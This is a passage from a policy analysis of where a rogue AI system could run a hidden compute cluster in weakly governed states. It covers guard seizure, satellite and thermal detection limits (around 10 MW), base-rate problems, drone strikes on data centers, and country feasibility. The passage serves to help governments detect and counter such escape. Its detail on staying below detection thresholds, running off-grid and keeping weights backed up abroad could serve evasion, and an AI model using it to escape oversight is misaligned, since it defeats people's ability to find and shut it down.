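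Lafarge paid about 1% of the plant's purchase price to keep it open for less than two years. The same share of a mid-size cluster's cost would be around $4.5 million, which its operator could easily afford. But one of the recipients took the plant anyway, and the people who made the payments were convicted partly because of them.

A Congolese gold mine shows what can happen after a seizure. The United Nations (2025) reports that M23 rebels took the Twangiza industrial mine in South Kivu. The mine's Chinese-run owner claims that they removed at least 500 kg of gold, worth some $70 million, in about five months. According to Mining Weekly's *M23 rebels loot $70m worth of gold from Congo mine since May*, the company also reported that it had lost $5 million of equipment and materials and could not reach more than 150 workers. It accused the rebels of using Rwandan technicians to help restart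 and expand the mine. It also claims that some employees helped the rebels smuggle out gold (Africanews, 2025). M23 rejects the accusations of theft (Miridzhanian, 2025).

On October 15, 2025, a drone strike destroyed the mine's power plant, and The Citizen reports that it was unclear who had carried it out. M23 controlled the ground but could not protect the plant from the air. A compute cluster in the same valley would also have lost power and stopped, even if the strike had missed every server.

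Guards can also turn against the owner even when the front line has not moved. In 2013 Ibrahim Jadhran, a commander in the force that guarded Libya's oil facilities, seized the main eastern export terminals and tried to sell the oil himself. He kept most of the terminals closed for much of the next three years. The commander of a computing site's guards would have the same power over its fuel and staff.

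A cluster is more tempting to steal than a cement plant because thieves can move it. The 1,250 servers in a mid-size H100 cluster weigh about 160 tonnes, or about eight heavy truckloads. A commander who could sell them for a quarter of Lui's price would make about $88 million. Payments of $5 million a year would take more than 17 years to match that, and payments of $20 million a year would take more than four. A commander who doubts he will hold the valley that long has good reason to take the servers.

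The operator could reduce the temptation by encrypting its drives, which would stop a thief from using the model once the power is off, but the chips would still be worth selling. Supplying cheap electricity to nearby towns could give residents a reason to want the site there. The backers of Virunga's hydropower project had similar hopes, but Jason Stearns, a former UN investigator, warns in NYU CIC's *Gorillas, militias, and Bitcoin* that militias can benefit from hydropower too and won't necessarily put down their guns. The best deterrent is probably a patron strong enough to punish the commander, such as a foreign government. The operator would then depend on the patron, which could take the cluster for itself.

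## How visible construction and operation would be

Satellite images would almost certainly reveal a frontier cluster, but a room-size cluster looks from above like any building with a few air conditioners. A mid-size cluster is close to the size at which detection from space starts to fail, so its discovery depends heavily on who is looking and whether people nearby talk about it.

### Before the machines arrive

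The earliest signs are purchases. A data center needs transformers, chillers and generators as well as chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that suppliers' public statements and private documents could help investigators find hidden sites. But an order from an unknown firm is not suspicious in itself, because secrecy is normal in this industry. Cleanview, a company that tracks American energy projects, says in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* that developers work through obscure holding companies for as long as they can. Meta, for example, used one called Wildcat LLC.

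The next sign is cleared land. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images, but each pixel covers 10 by 10 meters. A building for a mid-size cluster needs only about 2,000 square meters, or 20 pixels, and a shipping container covers less than a third of one pixel. Commercial images with 50-centimeter pixels would show the same building in about 8,000 pixels, enough to make out the equipment around it.

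*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington research group, follows a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, from bare ground. The company Khazna is building 20 data halls of 5 MW each there. An image from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards, five months before Khazna announced the project. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the company also moved its opening date from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for the first phase.

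A site of that size is visible for more than a year before it opens. A mid-size cluster in containers would need less land and perhaps a few months of work, so foreign governments would have less time to notice it and respond.

The Ajman study also started with a known location. FAS considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because even very large ones can look like other industrial buildings. It limited its study to sites of at least 50–100 MW, since smaller ones may be inside existing buildings.

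Epoch AI's searches also usually begin with a tip. Its *Methodology* lists news reports, company announcements, social media posts and other databases as starting points. After the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers scanned the county for cleared land and compared the buildings they found with an Amazon site in Indiana. If they were looking for a rogue cluster in Libya, they probably wouldn't know which area to scan or what the owner's buildings look like.

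The public map is still improving quickly. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that it covered 15% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it covered 46% by December 3, 2026, with a likely range of 30–79%. But the 96 sites on the map have 15.1 GW of IT power in total, according to Epoch AI, or an average of 157 MW. That average is at least ten times the power of a mid-size cluster, so the fact that the map shows no mid-size cluster in Somalia is very weak evidence that none exists there.

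### Estimating power from fans

Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse: a substation, a row of backup generators, and cooling equipment around the building or on its roof. The cooling equipment is the most informative, because its size depends on how much heat the chips produce. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit, measures its fans, and looks up how much heat similar products can remove. It then calculates:

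IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies.

At one Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model estimated the total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, close to the roughly 212 MW implied by the water flow listed in a permit for the building. Each fan can therefore remove about 15 MW of heat, enough that a single fan could cool a mid-size cluster.

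The method is not always that accurate. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. In practice, Epoch AI's results have fallen between 77% and 118% of other available figures, although the researchers had adjusted the model using some of the same data. Mistaking one type of equipment for another causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the model gave an implausible 1.5 GW for one building because the researchers had taken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

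Estimating computing capacity from power adds another error. Epoch AI often infers the type of chip from the owner's known purchases, which is impossible if nobody knows the owner. Suppose analysts estimate that an unidentified building in Libya has 10 MW of IT power, but the real figure could be anywhere from 5 to 20 MW. Old A100s need about 2.6 kW per H100-equivalent, while the chips in Colossus 2 need 0.85 kW. The building could therefore hold between about 2,000 and 24,000 H100-equivalents.

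Other documents can narrow such a range. FAS's second case is Colossus, xAI's first large site in Memphis, where satellite images show three substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two, 8 MW and 150 MW. The third was about as big as the larger one, which suggested another 150 MW, and the utility later confirmed this. Epoch AI's estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, compared with an expected 300 MW. The utility's announcements were more precise than these estimates, but nobody publishes such announcements for a militia's compound.

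### Heat, electricity, traffic and talk

Ordinary photographs show a data center's cooling equipment, and thermal images can also show whether that equipment is running. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a thermal image of a large Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, with pixels 3.5 meters wide. SatVu, the British company that released the image, says it shows heat from chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and reveals which parts of the site are running. SatVu wants to sell such images, but its claim is plausible. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, by the monitoring company SynMax, describes a drone flight over a 50 MW data center building with a reported startup date of October 2025. The cooling units on the roof were all cold, so SynMax concluded that the building was not yet running.

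SatVu launched a second thermal satellite in March 2026 and says a future fleet could photograph a site up to 20 times a day. At 3.5 meters per pixel, a mid-size cluster's building would cover about 160 pixels, and a container would cover two or three. The building might well stand out on a cool night, but the container probably wouldn't.

A site with its own generators gives off more heat than one on the grid. Gas engines supplying 20 MW of power at 35% efficiency also give off 37 MW of heat. At an oilfield, analysts might also notice that a flare had shrunk or gone out. Neither sign is specific to computing, since other industries run engines and oil companies sometimes capture their gas.

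A running cluster uses nearly the same amount of electricity day and night, whereas most shops and offices use much less at night. A utility could look for flat loads in its billing records, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines have them too. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10 GW. A 10 MW load is large enough for a utility to notice, but the utility can't tell from the load alone what the customer is doing. A 1 MW load could be a hospital, and millions of American businesses draw about 100 kW.

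Internet traffic is an even weaker sign, because a training run at one site moves almost all its data between chips inside the building, and a site that only runs models needs little bandwidth. Sensors for vibration, noise or radio emissions have to be near the building, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm suspicions about a site rather than to search a country.

The people involved may be the operator's biggest risk. A mid-size site would have roughly 100 guards and workers, and builders, truck drivers and officials would also know something about it. If each of the 100 independently had a 1% chance of revealing the site in a given year, the chance of at least one doing so would be 63%. With a crew of ten, it would be about 10%. The 1% figure is illustrative. Fear of a local militia could make the real figure lower, while unpaid wages or a large reward could make it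 much higher.

### The limit near 10 MW

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a site can be before each detection method fails. For satellite images, that limit depends on whether the cooling equipment looks odd for the size of the building.

| H100-equivalents | Visible cooling equipment | Ordinary places with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | A few air-conditioning units beside a 12-meter container | 43% of American commercial buildings |
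| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers, which look like long boxes | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Mainly buildings many times larger |

In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings over about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a building of 2,000 square meters is unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder.

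Koopmanschap and Barten's main evidence is a program that sorts satellite images into data centers and other buildings. Josh Clymer, who co-wrote METR's study of rogue replication, published it in 2025. They report that the program recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

The sample evidently had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true detection limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are too few to show that small sites are invisible. A program that detects half of them would miss four in a row one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10 MW figure rests on this one analysis, which shows that detection at that size is possible but doesn't establish the smallest size anyone can detect. Intelligence agencies may do better than public research.

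Recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than finding one in a country, so Clymer's results are compatible with FAS's doubts about searching from scratch. A government would probably recognize a mid-size cluster in a valley it already suspected, but it might overlook the same cluster for a long time if it had no idea where to look.

The limit is also a limit on power, and each megawatt supports more computing every year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips deliver about 1.6 times as much performance per watt each year. At that rate, a site that now holds 10,000 H100-equivalents could hold about 41,000 in three years and 105,000 in five without using more power. They recommend tracking chips instead of data centers partly for this reason. An operator limited to second-hand H100s would not benefit, but one who could keep buying new chips might eventually fit a large cluster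 into a building that satellites can barely detect.

This assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can fully rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They also say researchers have barely studied concealment. Chip sales records set only a loose upper bound on hidden compute, since about a million chips might have no traceable owner.

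Hiding a big site well takes money, skilled builders and people who keep quiet, so a permissive state with a disciplined security service could do it more easily than a militia. A militia with a small site may not need to hide it.

### One site among 10,000 buildings

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is very rare. Suppose a region has 10,000 buildings that might be data centers, and one of them contains a rogue cluster. A program examines pictures of all 10,000. It always recognizes the real site, but it also flags 1% of the ordinary buildings by mistake:

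false alarms = 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

chance that a flagged building is the real site = 1 ÷ (1 + 100) ≈ 1%

Although the program classifies about 99% of the buildings correctly, about 99% of the 101 buildings it flags are false alarms. Inspectors could visit all 101 in a few weeks in a peaceful country, but even one visit could be dangerous where armed groups control the roads.

A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. The table assumes that each test wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings and catches the real site 90% of the time. A building stays on the list only if every test flags it.

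| Tests | Ordinary buildings on the list | Chance that a listed building is the real site | Chance that the real site is on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 1% | 90% |
| Two | 1 | 45% | 81% |
| Three | 0.01 | 99% | 73% |

Each extra test makes an alarm more trustworthy but increases the risk of ruling out the real site. Independent tests are also hard to find. A cold store might look like a data center in both a photograph and a thermal image. Utility records would be more independent, but a site with its own generators doesn't appear in them.

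The same arithmetic applies when a search finds nothing. If analysts think there is a 10% chance that a country has a hidden cluster, and their test would find it 90% of the time, an unsuccessful search lowers the chance to about 1%. But if the test misses every site of that size, as Clymer's program missed the four small ones, the chance stays at 10%.

### Whether weak states make hiding easier

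A cluster is in some ways more conspicuous in a poor country. A total load of 20 MW is ordinary in Virginia but would be at least 7% of all the electricity in Somalia. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that public satellite images already show the power lines to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which need about as much electricity as large data centers. A new line is easy to notice in a region with few such lines, and so are the daily tanker trucks at a site that runs on diesel.

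The list of candidates is shorter too. If a country has only 300 buildings with heavy cooling equipment or their own substation, a 1% false-alarm rate gives three false alarms instead of 100, and analysts could study each one for weeks. The rate might be higher, though, because a program trained on pictures of American buildings could make more mistakes in Libya.

A government could afford to search a whole country. FAS puts the price of commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, photographing the entire country once would cost about $10 million for Somalia, $26 million for Libya and $35 million for Congo. A search could skip most of the desert and forest, since a cluster needs a road and a source of power. Clouds block ordinary photographs, which is a bigger problem in Congo than in Libya.

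But where government is weak, much of the evidence on the ground is missing. Epoch AI relies heavily on permits, especially the air-quality permits that American data centers need for their generators, and finds that these documents vary widely between countries. A militia-held district may have no permit office, no reliable billing records and few journalists who can visit safely.

The public response to xAI's gas turbines in Memphis would also be hard to repeat in eastern Congo. FAS reports that xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 in April 2025. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The photographs mattered because people could fly over the site, compare the number of turbines with a permit, and complain to officials who could enforce it, none of which would be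 certain in eastern Congo.

A mid-size cluster in a weak state would probably be easier to hide from journalists and independent researchers than from a major power's intelligence agencies. The agencies have better satellites, can pay informants, and don't depend on local permit records. But these advantages only help if the agencies are looking, and their analysts will mostly be focused on other things until someone suspects a rogue cluster in a country such as Somalia.

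In a functioning but lax state such as Kenya, the same site would stand out less in satellite images but would leave more permits, press reports and billing records. A room-size cluster would be nearly impossible to find from above in either country.

### Knowing what the site is for

Satellite images can reveal a data center but not who uses it or, as Sastry and colleagues point out, which AI models run there. Even in the United States, Epoch AI often knows a data center's owner and address but not its users.

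Bitcoin mines are the facilities most likely to be confused with AI datacentres, because they have similar heat, fans and constant loads, and several weakly governed countries already have them. Measuring the power supply can reveal more. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) cites an experiment in which a probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training from inference and other work with 97% accuracy, but someone has to get inside the building to attach the probe.

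Even that would not show whether a businessman, a criminal or no human is in charge. Evidence of a rogue AI system would more likely come from outside the site, such as payments for the chips, attacks traced to its internet addresses, or testimony from a technician who wants to leave. This evidence could also emerge before anyone has identified the site. Investigators who trace a series of break-ins to a network in one town have only a few dozen buildings to check, which makes the base-rate problem much smaller.

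Misjudging a building's use can do serious harm. In August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, claiming that it was linked to al-Qaeda and to nerve gas production. The strike destroyed the factory, which was one of Sudan's main sources of medicine. The missiles hit the intended building, but the evidence about what it made came largely from a soil sample, and many experts and former officials later doubted that evidence.

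### Attacking a fixed site

On March 1, 2026, the day after the first American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that two in the United Arab Emirates took direct hits and one in Bahrain was damaged when a drone landed nearby. The attacks damaged the buildings and their power supply, and the fire-suppression systems caused water damage. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

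Amazon spreads its computers across several sites so that customers can keep working if one fails. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in its Emirati region at once, disrupting banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service. In September, Amazon said it could not restart one site in the Emirates and several in Bahrain (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026).

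If Amazon could not protect its buildings in two rich and well-armed countries, the operator of a cluster in Libya would have little hope of doing so against a determined government. An attacker could also stop the site by hitting its power supply, as at the Congolese gold mine. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) adds cooling equipment, much of which is outdoors, as another weak point. Stronger buildings, jamming and air defenses are expensive and may not stop a sustained attack by cheap drones. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, the Emirates began to consider underground data centers after the strikes, but few weakly governed states could afford them.

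Iran's targets were easy to find, however, because Amazon is a public company whose customers know which regions it serves. Iran also attacked without publicly proving what the computers did. Its Revolutionary Guards said they had hit the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work, and Amazon declined to comment. A government frightened enough of a rogue cluster might likewise attack without waiting for proof.

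The host's politics would affect the decision to strike more than its defenses would. The United States has carried out airstrikes against al-Shabaab in Somalia for years, with the Somali government's consent, so striking a cluster in al-Shabaab's territory would be a small diplomatic step. Striking one in a country under Chinese or Russian protection would be far more dangerous. If the site were in the middle of a city or a refugee camp, even a government willing to strike might prefer to cut off the site's fuel or send soldiers.

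Destroying the building would not necessarily destroy the AI system. Most of Amazon's affected customers in the Emirates got their services running again elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. In Bahrain, Amazon could not recover data that existed only there. An AI system with a copy of its weights in another country would lose its chips and any data not backed up, but could start again wherever it could get more chips.

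## Which countries could host what

Almost any country could host a room-size cluster, and most weak states with some energy could probably host a mid-size one if its operator could get the chips. A large cluster also needs suppliers that will deliver openly and someone who can guarantee the power. Kazakhstan, Malaysia and the Gulf states have both, but they are not weakly governed. Among weakly governed countries, Nigeria and Ethiopia come closest to having both.

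### The test and its results

A cluster of any size needs firm power, a workable site, a way to bring in chips, an internet connection, and labor. A workable site has road access, a way to remove heat, and somebody who can protect it for several years.

The table gives the condition that would probably fail first in each case. The verdicts are rough judgments for a project that has enough money and the consent of whoever controls the territory, and that no major power is already trying to stop. An operator with an unusually strong patron might do better. Every place listed could support a room-size cluster, so the table starts with the next size up.

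| Place | Mid-size | Large | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia | Doubtful: chips, then fuel | No: power | No: power |
| Libya | Possible with smuggled chips, but hard to protect | Unlikely: chips | No: chips |
| Myanmar's borderlands | Possible with smuggled chips, but short of power | No: power | No: power |
| Ethiopia | Yes, with a power contract | Possible, but the utility has stopped signing contracts | No: power |
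| Congo | Possible at a mine or dam, with smuggled chips | Unlikely: chips, then power | No: power |
| Iraq | Possible on flared gas, with smuggled chips | Unlikely: chips | No: chips |
| Nigeria | Yes, on private gas power | Possible, if the gas supply is steady | No: power |
| Kenya | Yes | Possible, but power is tight | No: power |
| Kazakhstan | Yes, with a US license | Under construction, with a US license | Not yet: power |
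| Malaysia | Yes, with a US license | Yes, with a US license | Not yet: power |
| Gulf states | Yes, with a US license | Yes, with a US license | Under construction in the Emirates, but exposed to attack |

In the five places under an American arms embargo (Somalia, Libya, Myanmar, Congo and Iraq), getting chips is usually the first obstacle. Internet access is not the first obstacle in any country, because a mid-size cluster can send all its text through a dozen or so satellite terminals. Nor is labor, since a few dozen skilled people can run a mid-size site, though a shortage of engineers could limit how well a large cluster trains models.

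### Somalia, Libya and Myanmar's borderlands

A 20 MW site in Somalia would probably have to generate all its own electricity. Berbera, in the breakaway region of Somaliland, is probably the best location because it has a modern container port, an undersea cable and better security than the south. But Somaliland's leaders have sought foreign recognition for more than thirty years, and sheltering a rogue cluster would badly damage their chances. Al-Shabaab might be a more willing host, but it controls no port like Berbera.

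Libya has much more energy and money. The steelworks at Misrata already has much of what a mid-size cluster needs, including its own harbor and power station. The operator would still have to smuggle in 10,000 chips, slightly more than Lui's company allegedly sent to China. A large cluster would take more chips than prosecutors allege in the whole Super Micro case. The site may be harder to protect than to power, because Libyan militias have changed sides repeatedly since 2011, and the operator's protector could become an enemy while the chips are still useful.

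The scam compounds on Myanmar's border with Thailand may be the closest existing thing to a haven for a mid-size cluster. Their owners have money, have built small towns in militia territory, and have many workers with computer skills, some of them held against their will. Thailand, one of the transit countries in the smuggling cases, is across a river.

Dependence on Thailand is also the compounds' main weakness. In February 2025, Thailand cut off their electricity, fuel and internet connections. The compounds kept running on generators, but a mid-size cluster would need several tanker trucks of diesel a day, much of it smuggled over the same border. Militias farther north depend on China in a similar way. In September 2023, the United Wa State Army, which runs its own territory on the Chinese border, handed over more than a thousand scam suspects to Beijing.

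### Ethiopia, Congo, Iraq and Nigeria

Nigeria is probably the weak state best able to host a large cluster. It is outside the embargo, several undersea cables land at Lagos, and companies there are used to generating their own electricity. The Dangote oil refinery near Lagos has a 435 MW power plant, more than a large cluster needs. But few companies could build a plant like it, and any that tried would depend on gas pipelines that thieves and saboteurs often damage. An order for 100,000 chips would also attract attention in Washington, even if it needed no license.

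Ethiopia has already supplied Bitcoin miners with enough electricity for a large cluster, but an AI operator would have to persuade the state utility to start signing contracts again. The country's newest dam, the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam, would not make a frontier cluster practical, because the cluster would use at least two thirds of the dam's average output. The dam opened in September 2025 and has over 5 GW of turbines, but the flow of the Blue Nile limits its average output to roughly 1.8 GW.

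*Bridging the new digital divide*, by the mobile phone industry's trade association, GSMA, lists high import taxes on hardware among the obstacles to computing in Ethiopia. Even a 10% tax on $350 million of servers would cost $35 million, so an operator might have a reason to smuggle chips it could import legally.

Most of Congo's potential hydropower is undeveloped. Engineers have said for decades that dams at Inga could produce around 40 GW, more than 20 times what the two existing ones can. A mine or a small dam could spare enough power for a mid-size cluster, but a large cluster would probably have to wait years for repairs to turbines and power lines.

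Iraq has gas, oil money and several armed forces that don't fully obey the government. The Kurdistan Region in the north has its own government and troops, which makes it one of the more orderly places for a site. But in November 2025 an attack on the Khor Mor gas field caused power cuts across much of the region. A cluster there would have lost power too, unless it had another source of fuel.

### Kazakhstan, Malaysia and the Gulf states

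There is no public evidence that any of these governments would shelter a cluster serving a rogue AI system. They have good reason not to, because their planned data centers depend on American chips and the US government could stop the deliveries.

Unlike in Libya or Congo, a few officials in these states could arrange a large site and keep outsiders from learning what ran there. In the Emirates, for example, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan controls G42, which leads the main AI project, and he is also the national security adviser and the president's brother. The same concentration of power would let the government close a rogue cluster very quickly if it wanted to.

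Malaysia is open to a different kind of misuse, by a private company using false paperwork without the government's knowledge. The state of Johor, next to Singapore, has hundreds of megawatts of data centers, many serving foreign customers, so a mid-size cluster there would look ordinary.

Saudi Arabia has similar ambitions to the Emirates. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state company. Each could receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, or roughly 80,000 H100s, which is close to the size of a large cluster.

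### What companies have built outside the hubs

Legal projects show what a builder can achieve with a government's help. Africa has few of them and hosts 0.6% of the world's data center capacity, according to Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026).

| Project | Main companies | Size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hrazdan, Armenia | Firebird | 15 MW, 6,144 B200 chips | Opened in August 2026 |
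| Data Center Valley, Kazakhstan | Kazakhtelecom, Firebird | 50 MW at first | Due in June 2027 |
| Astana, Kazakhstan | Freedom Holding | Up to 100 MW | Under construction |
| Stargate UAE | G42, OpenAI, Oracle | 200 MW at first, then 1 GW | First part due by the end of 2026 |
| Olkaria, Kenya | Microsoft, G42 | 100 MW at first | Stalled |
| Cape Town, South Africa | Cassava | Over 2,000 chips | Running |
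| Johannesburg, South Africa | Cassava | 20 MW | No construction date |

The Armenian site is the most informative because it is a mid-size cluster in a small country that isn't rich. *Armenia's new AI factory is a US export licence made physical* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Firebird, an American company, got its export license in November 2025 and opened the site nine months later. The first phase cost $500 million. Its chips are equivalent to roughly 13,000 H100s, so the cost was about $38,000 per H100-equivalent, close to the Omaha average.

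Firebird plans to expand the site to 300 MW by the end of 2027, which would be much harder. At 15 MW the site uses about 2% of Armenia's electricity, and at 300 MW it would use more than a third. Epress.am's *AI Data Center in Hrazdan Proceeds While Environmental Checks Are Bypassed* (2025) estimated 12–13% for the first phase, but it assumed 100 MW for the same 6,144 chips, or over 16 kW each, which is far too much. The environment ministry told Epress.am that Firebird had filed no environmental assessment, so the project may have moved quickly partly because Firebird skipped steps.

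Firebird is also a partner in Data Center Valley, in the Kazakh coal town of Ekibastuz. Accounts of the project's size differ. Firebird (2026) says it has secured 125 MW there and has American export approval. Trend's *Kazakhstan secures $10B for AI Data Center Valley backed by NVIDIA* gives a total of 250 MW. It reports that the 125 MW first phase will have about 100,000 chips and cost $5 billion, with state-run Kazakhtelecom paying $1 billion. If most of those chips are Nvidia's Rubin chips, 125 MW is too little power, since 100,000 of them would need as much as 315 MW at up to 227 kW per rack of 72. The chip count may include later phases.

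In the Emirates, construction of Abu Dhabi's 5 GW UAE-US AI campus continued through the war with Iran. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reports that Khazna, the builder, had enclosed two 100 MW buildings within about a year of the project's announcement and had stored equipment on the site before the war disrupted shipping. In Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026), the Emirati ambassador to Washington said the first advanced chips had arrived in the country by May. But in late October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) still described the first phase's progress as unclear.

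The war changed the plans for the rest of the campus. Four people familiar with the project told Reuters that the Emirates would probably replace the single 5 GW site with a network of smaller ones (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). Each site would need its own grid connection, cooling and backup power, which would add to the cost. G42 says the work is going as planned.

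Cassava has grown since its first order of a few hundred chips but is still well short of a mid-size cluster. Bannier reports in *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs* that its South African chief executive attributes the uncertainty over Johannesburg to competing demands for money and capacity, even though customers filled the company's existing sites sooner than it expected. The company hopes to have 40,000 chips across Africa by 2030, which would need over 100 MW. Its nearer goal is 12,000 chips in five countries, including Nigeria and Kenya, at a cost of up to $720 million, according to The Herald Ghana's *Cassava plans $720m AI infrastructure expansion across five African countries* (2026). Even that whole program would hardly be larger than one or two mid-size clusters.

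### What draws builders to a country

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a financial model to explain where companies put AI data centers. The study, for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, estimates what a 100 MW site in each of ten countries would be worth to its owner over the site's lifetime. The model includes the cost of chips, construction, power, staff and taxes. Its estimate for a site in the United States is about $10 billion.

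| Change to an American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Doubling the price of electricity | $441 million |
| Losing typical state tax breaks | $338 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers, partly passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
| A hot climate instead of one like Finland's | $60 million |

Delay is expensive because a 100 MW site full of recent chips can earn nearly $200 million a month. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it takes about 22 months to get from approval to the first running chips in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. A government that controls the utilities, as the Emirati one does, can put a data center at the front of the queue.

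Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are tentative, and none of their ten countries is weakly governed. But the estimates help explain why cheap energy attracts so few AI companies to places like Libya. In the model, even free electricity would add only about $441 million to the site's value. A 5% chance of losing the whole site soon after it opened would lower that value by about $500 million, which is more than free electricity would add.

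War can make even a rich, orderly country a worse host. If it delayed construction by a year, raised building costs by a fifth and required expensive insurance, the Emirates would fall from first place to sixth. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a price of $5 million for $100 million of war insurance in the Gulf. At that rate, insuring a $450 million mid-size cluster would cost about $22 million, half as much as running it on diesel for a year. An insurer might not cover a site in Somalia at any price.

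A rogue operator would calculate differently, because it doesn't need to make a profit and can't buy insurance. It would still want to build quickly, since every month of construction gives someone another chance to find the site. Permits wouldn't delay construction in a militia's territory, but getting chips and equipment there could easily take longer than getting a permit in Texas.

### Kazakhstan and Kenya compared

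Kazakhstan has a local surplus of energy and Kenya doesn't, yet either could host a mid-size cluster. The difference shows only at larger sizes.

| Condition | Kazakhstan (Ekibastuz) | Kenya (Olkaria) |
|---|---|---|
| Firm power | 300 MW available beside two coal power stations | 950 MW of geothermal power, but existing customers need it |
| Site | Open land and very cold winters | Cool highland air |
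| Chips | Need a US license, which Firebird has | Normally need no US license |
| Link | Overland fiber through neighboring countries | Several undersea cables at Mombasa, about 500 km away |
| Labor | Power engineers and former Bitcoin miners | Geothermal engineers and Nairobi's data center staff |

Ekibastuz has so much power because it is next to some of the world's largest open coal mines. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan in Talks With Global Tech Giants for Data Center Valley* (2026) reports that investors can connect directly to the nearby power stations. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan builds $5 billion AI data center hub in Ekibastuz* gives a starting price of 2.5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, even less than Ethiopia's old tariff for cryptocurrency miners. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Secures $10 Billion AI Investment With NVIDIA, Firebird* (2026) reports that an Nvidia vice president named energy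 as the country's main attraction.

A mid-size cluster would use about 7% of the 300 MW available, and a large one about two thirds. A frontier cluster would need four or five times the available power, so power would be the first constraint at that size. The government hopes to expand the site to 1 GW, but so far only the first 50 MW building has an opening date, according to Cyprus Mail's *NVIDIA chief backs Kazakhstan’s ambition to export AI computing* (2026).

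The surplus would be of little use to an operator the government disliked. In January 2022 Kazakhstan cut off the internet for several days during mass protests, and later that month it disconnected cryptocurrency miners from the grid. The power stations may also be less reliable than their size suggests. The heating plant in Ekibastuz broke down in November 2022, leaving many residents without heat at around −30 °C.

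When Microsoft's project in Kenya stalled, President William Ruto blamed power shortages, saying that running it would mean switching off half the country. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reports that the full project would take a third of Kenya's 3,000 MW of capacity, but that share is for the eventual 1 GW site. The 100 MW first phase would have added only about 4% to Kenya's record peak demand, which Thubron's *Microsoft's $1 billion Kenya AI data center* gives as 2,444 MW.

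Money seems a better explanation for the delay. Microsoft and G42 wanted Kenya to guarantee yearly payments for a fixed amount of computing, and talks stalled when the government couldn't agree to the amount, according to NDTV's *Microsoft's $1 Billion Kenya Data Centre Project Halts Over Payment*. Semafor also found that Kenya's treasury never approved the funding. Ruto was trying to raise $38 billion for power plants and other infrastructure at the time, so he had a reason to emphasize electricity. A Kenyan official says the project is still alive, but in September Whitehead (2026), in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*, still called it Microsoft's most stalled African project.

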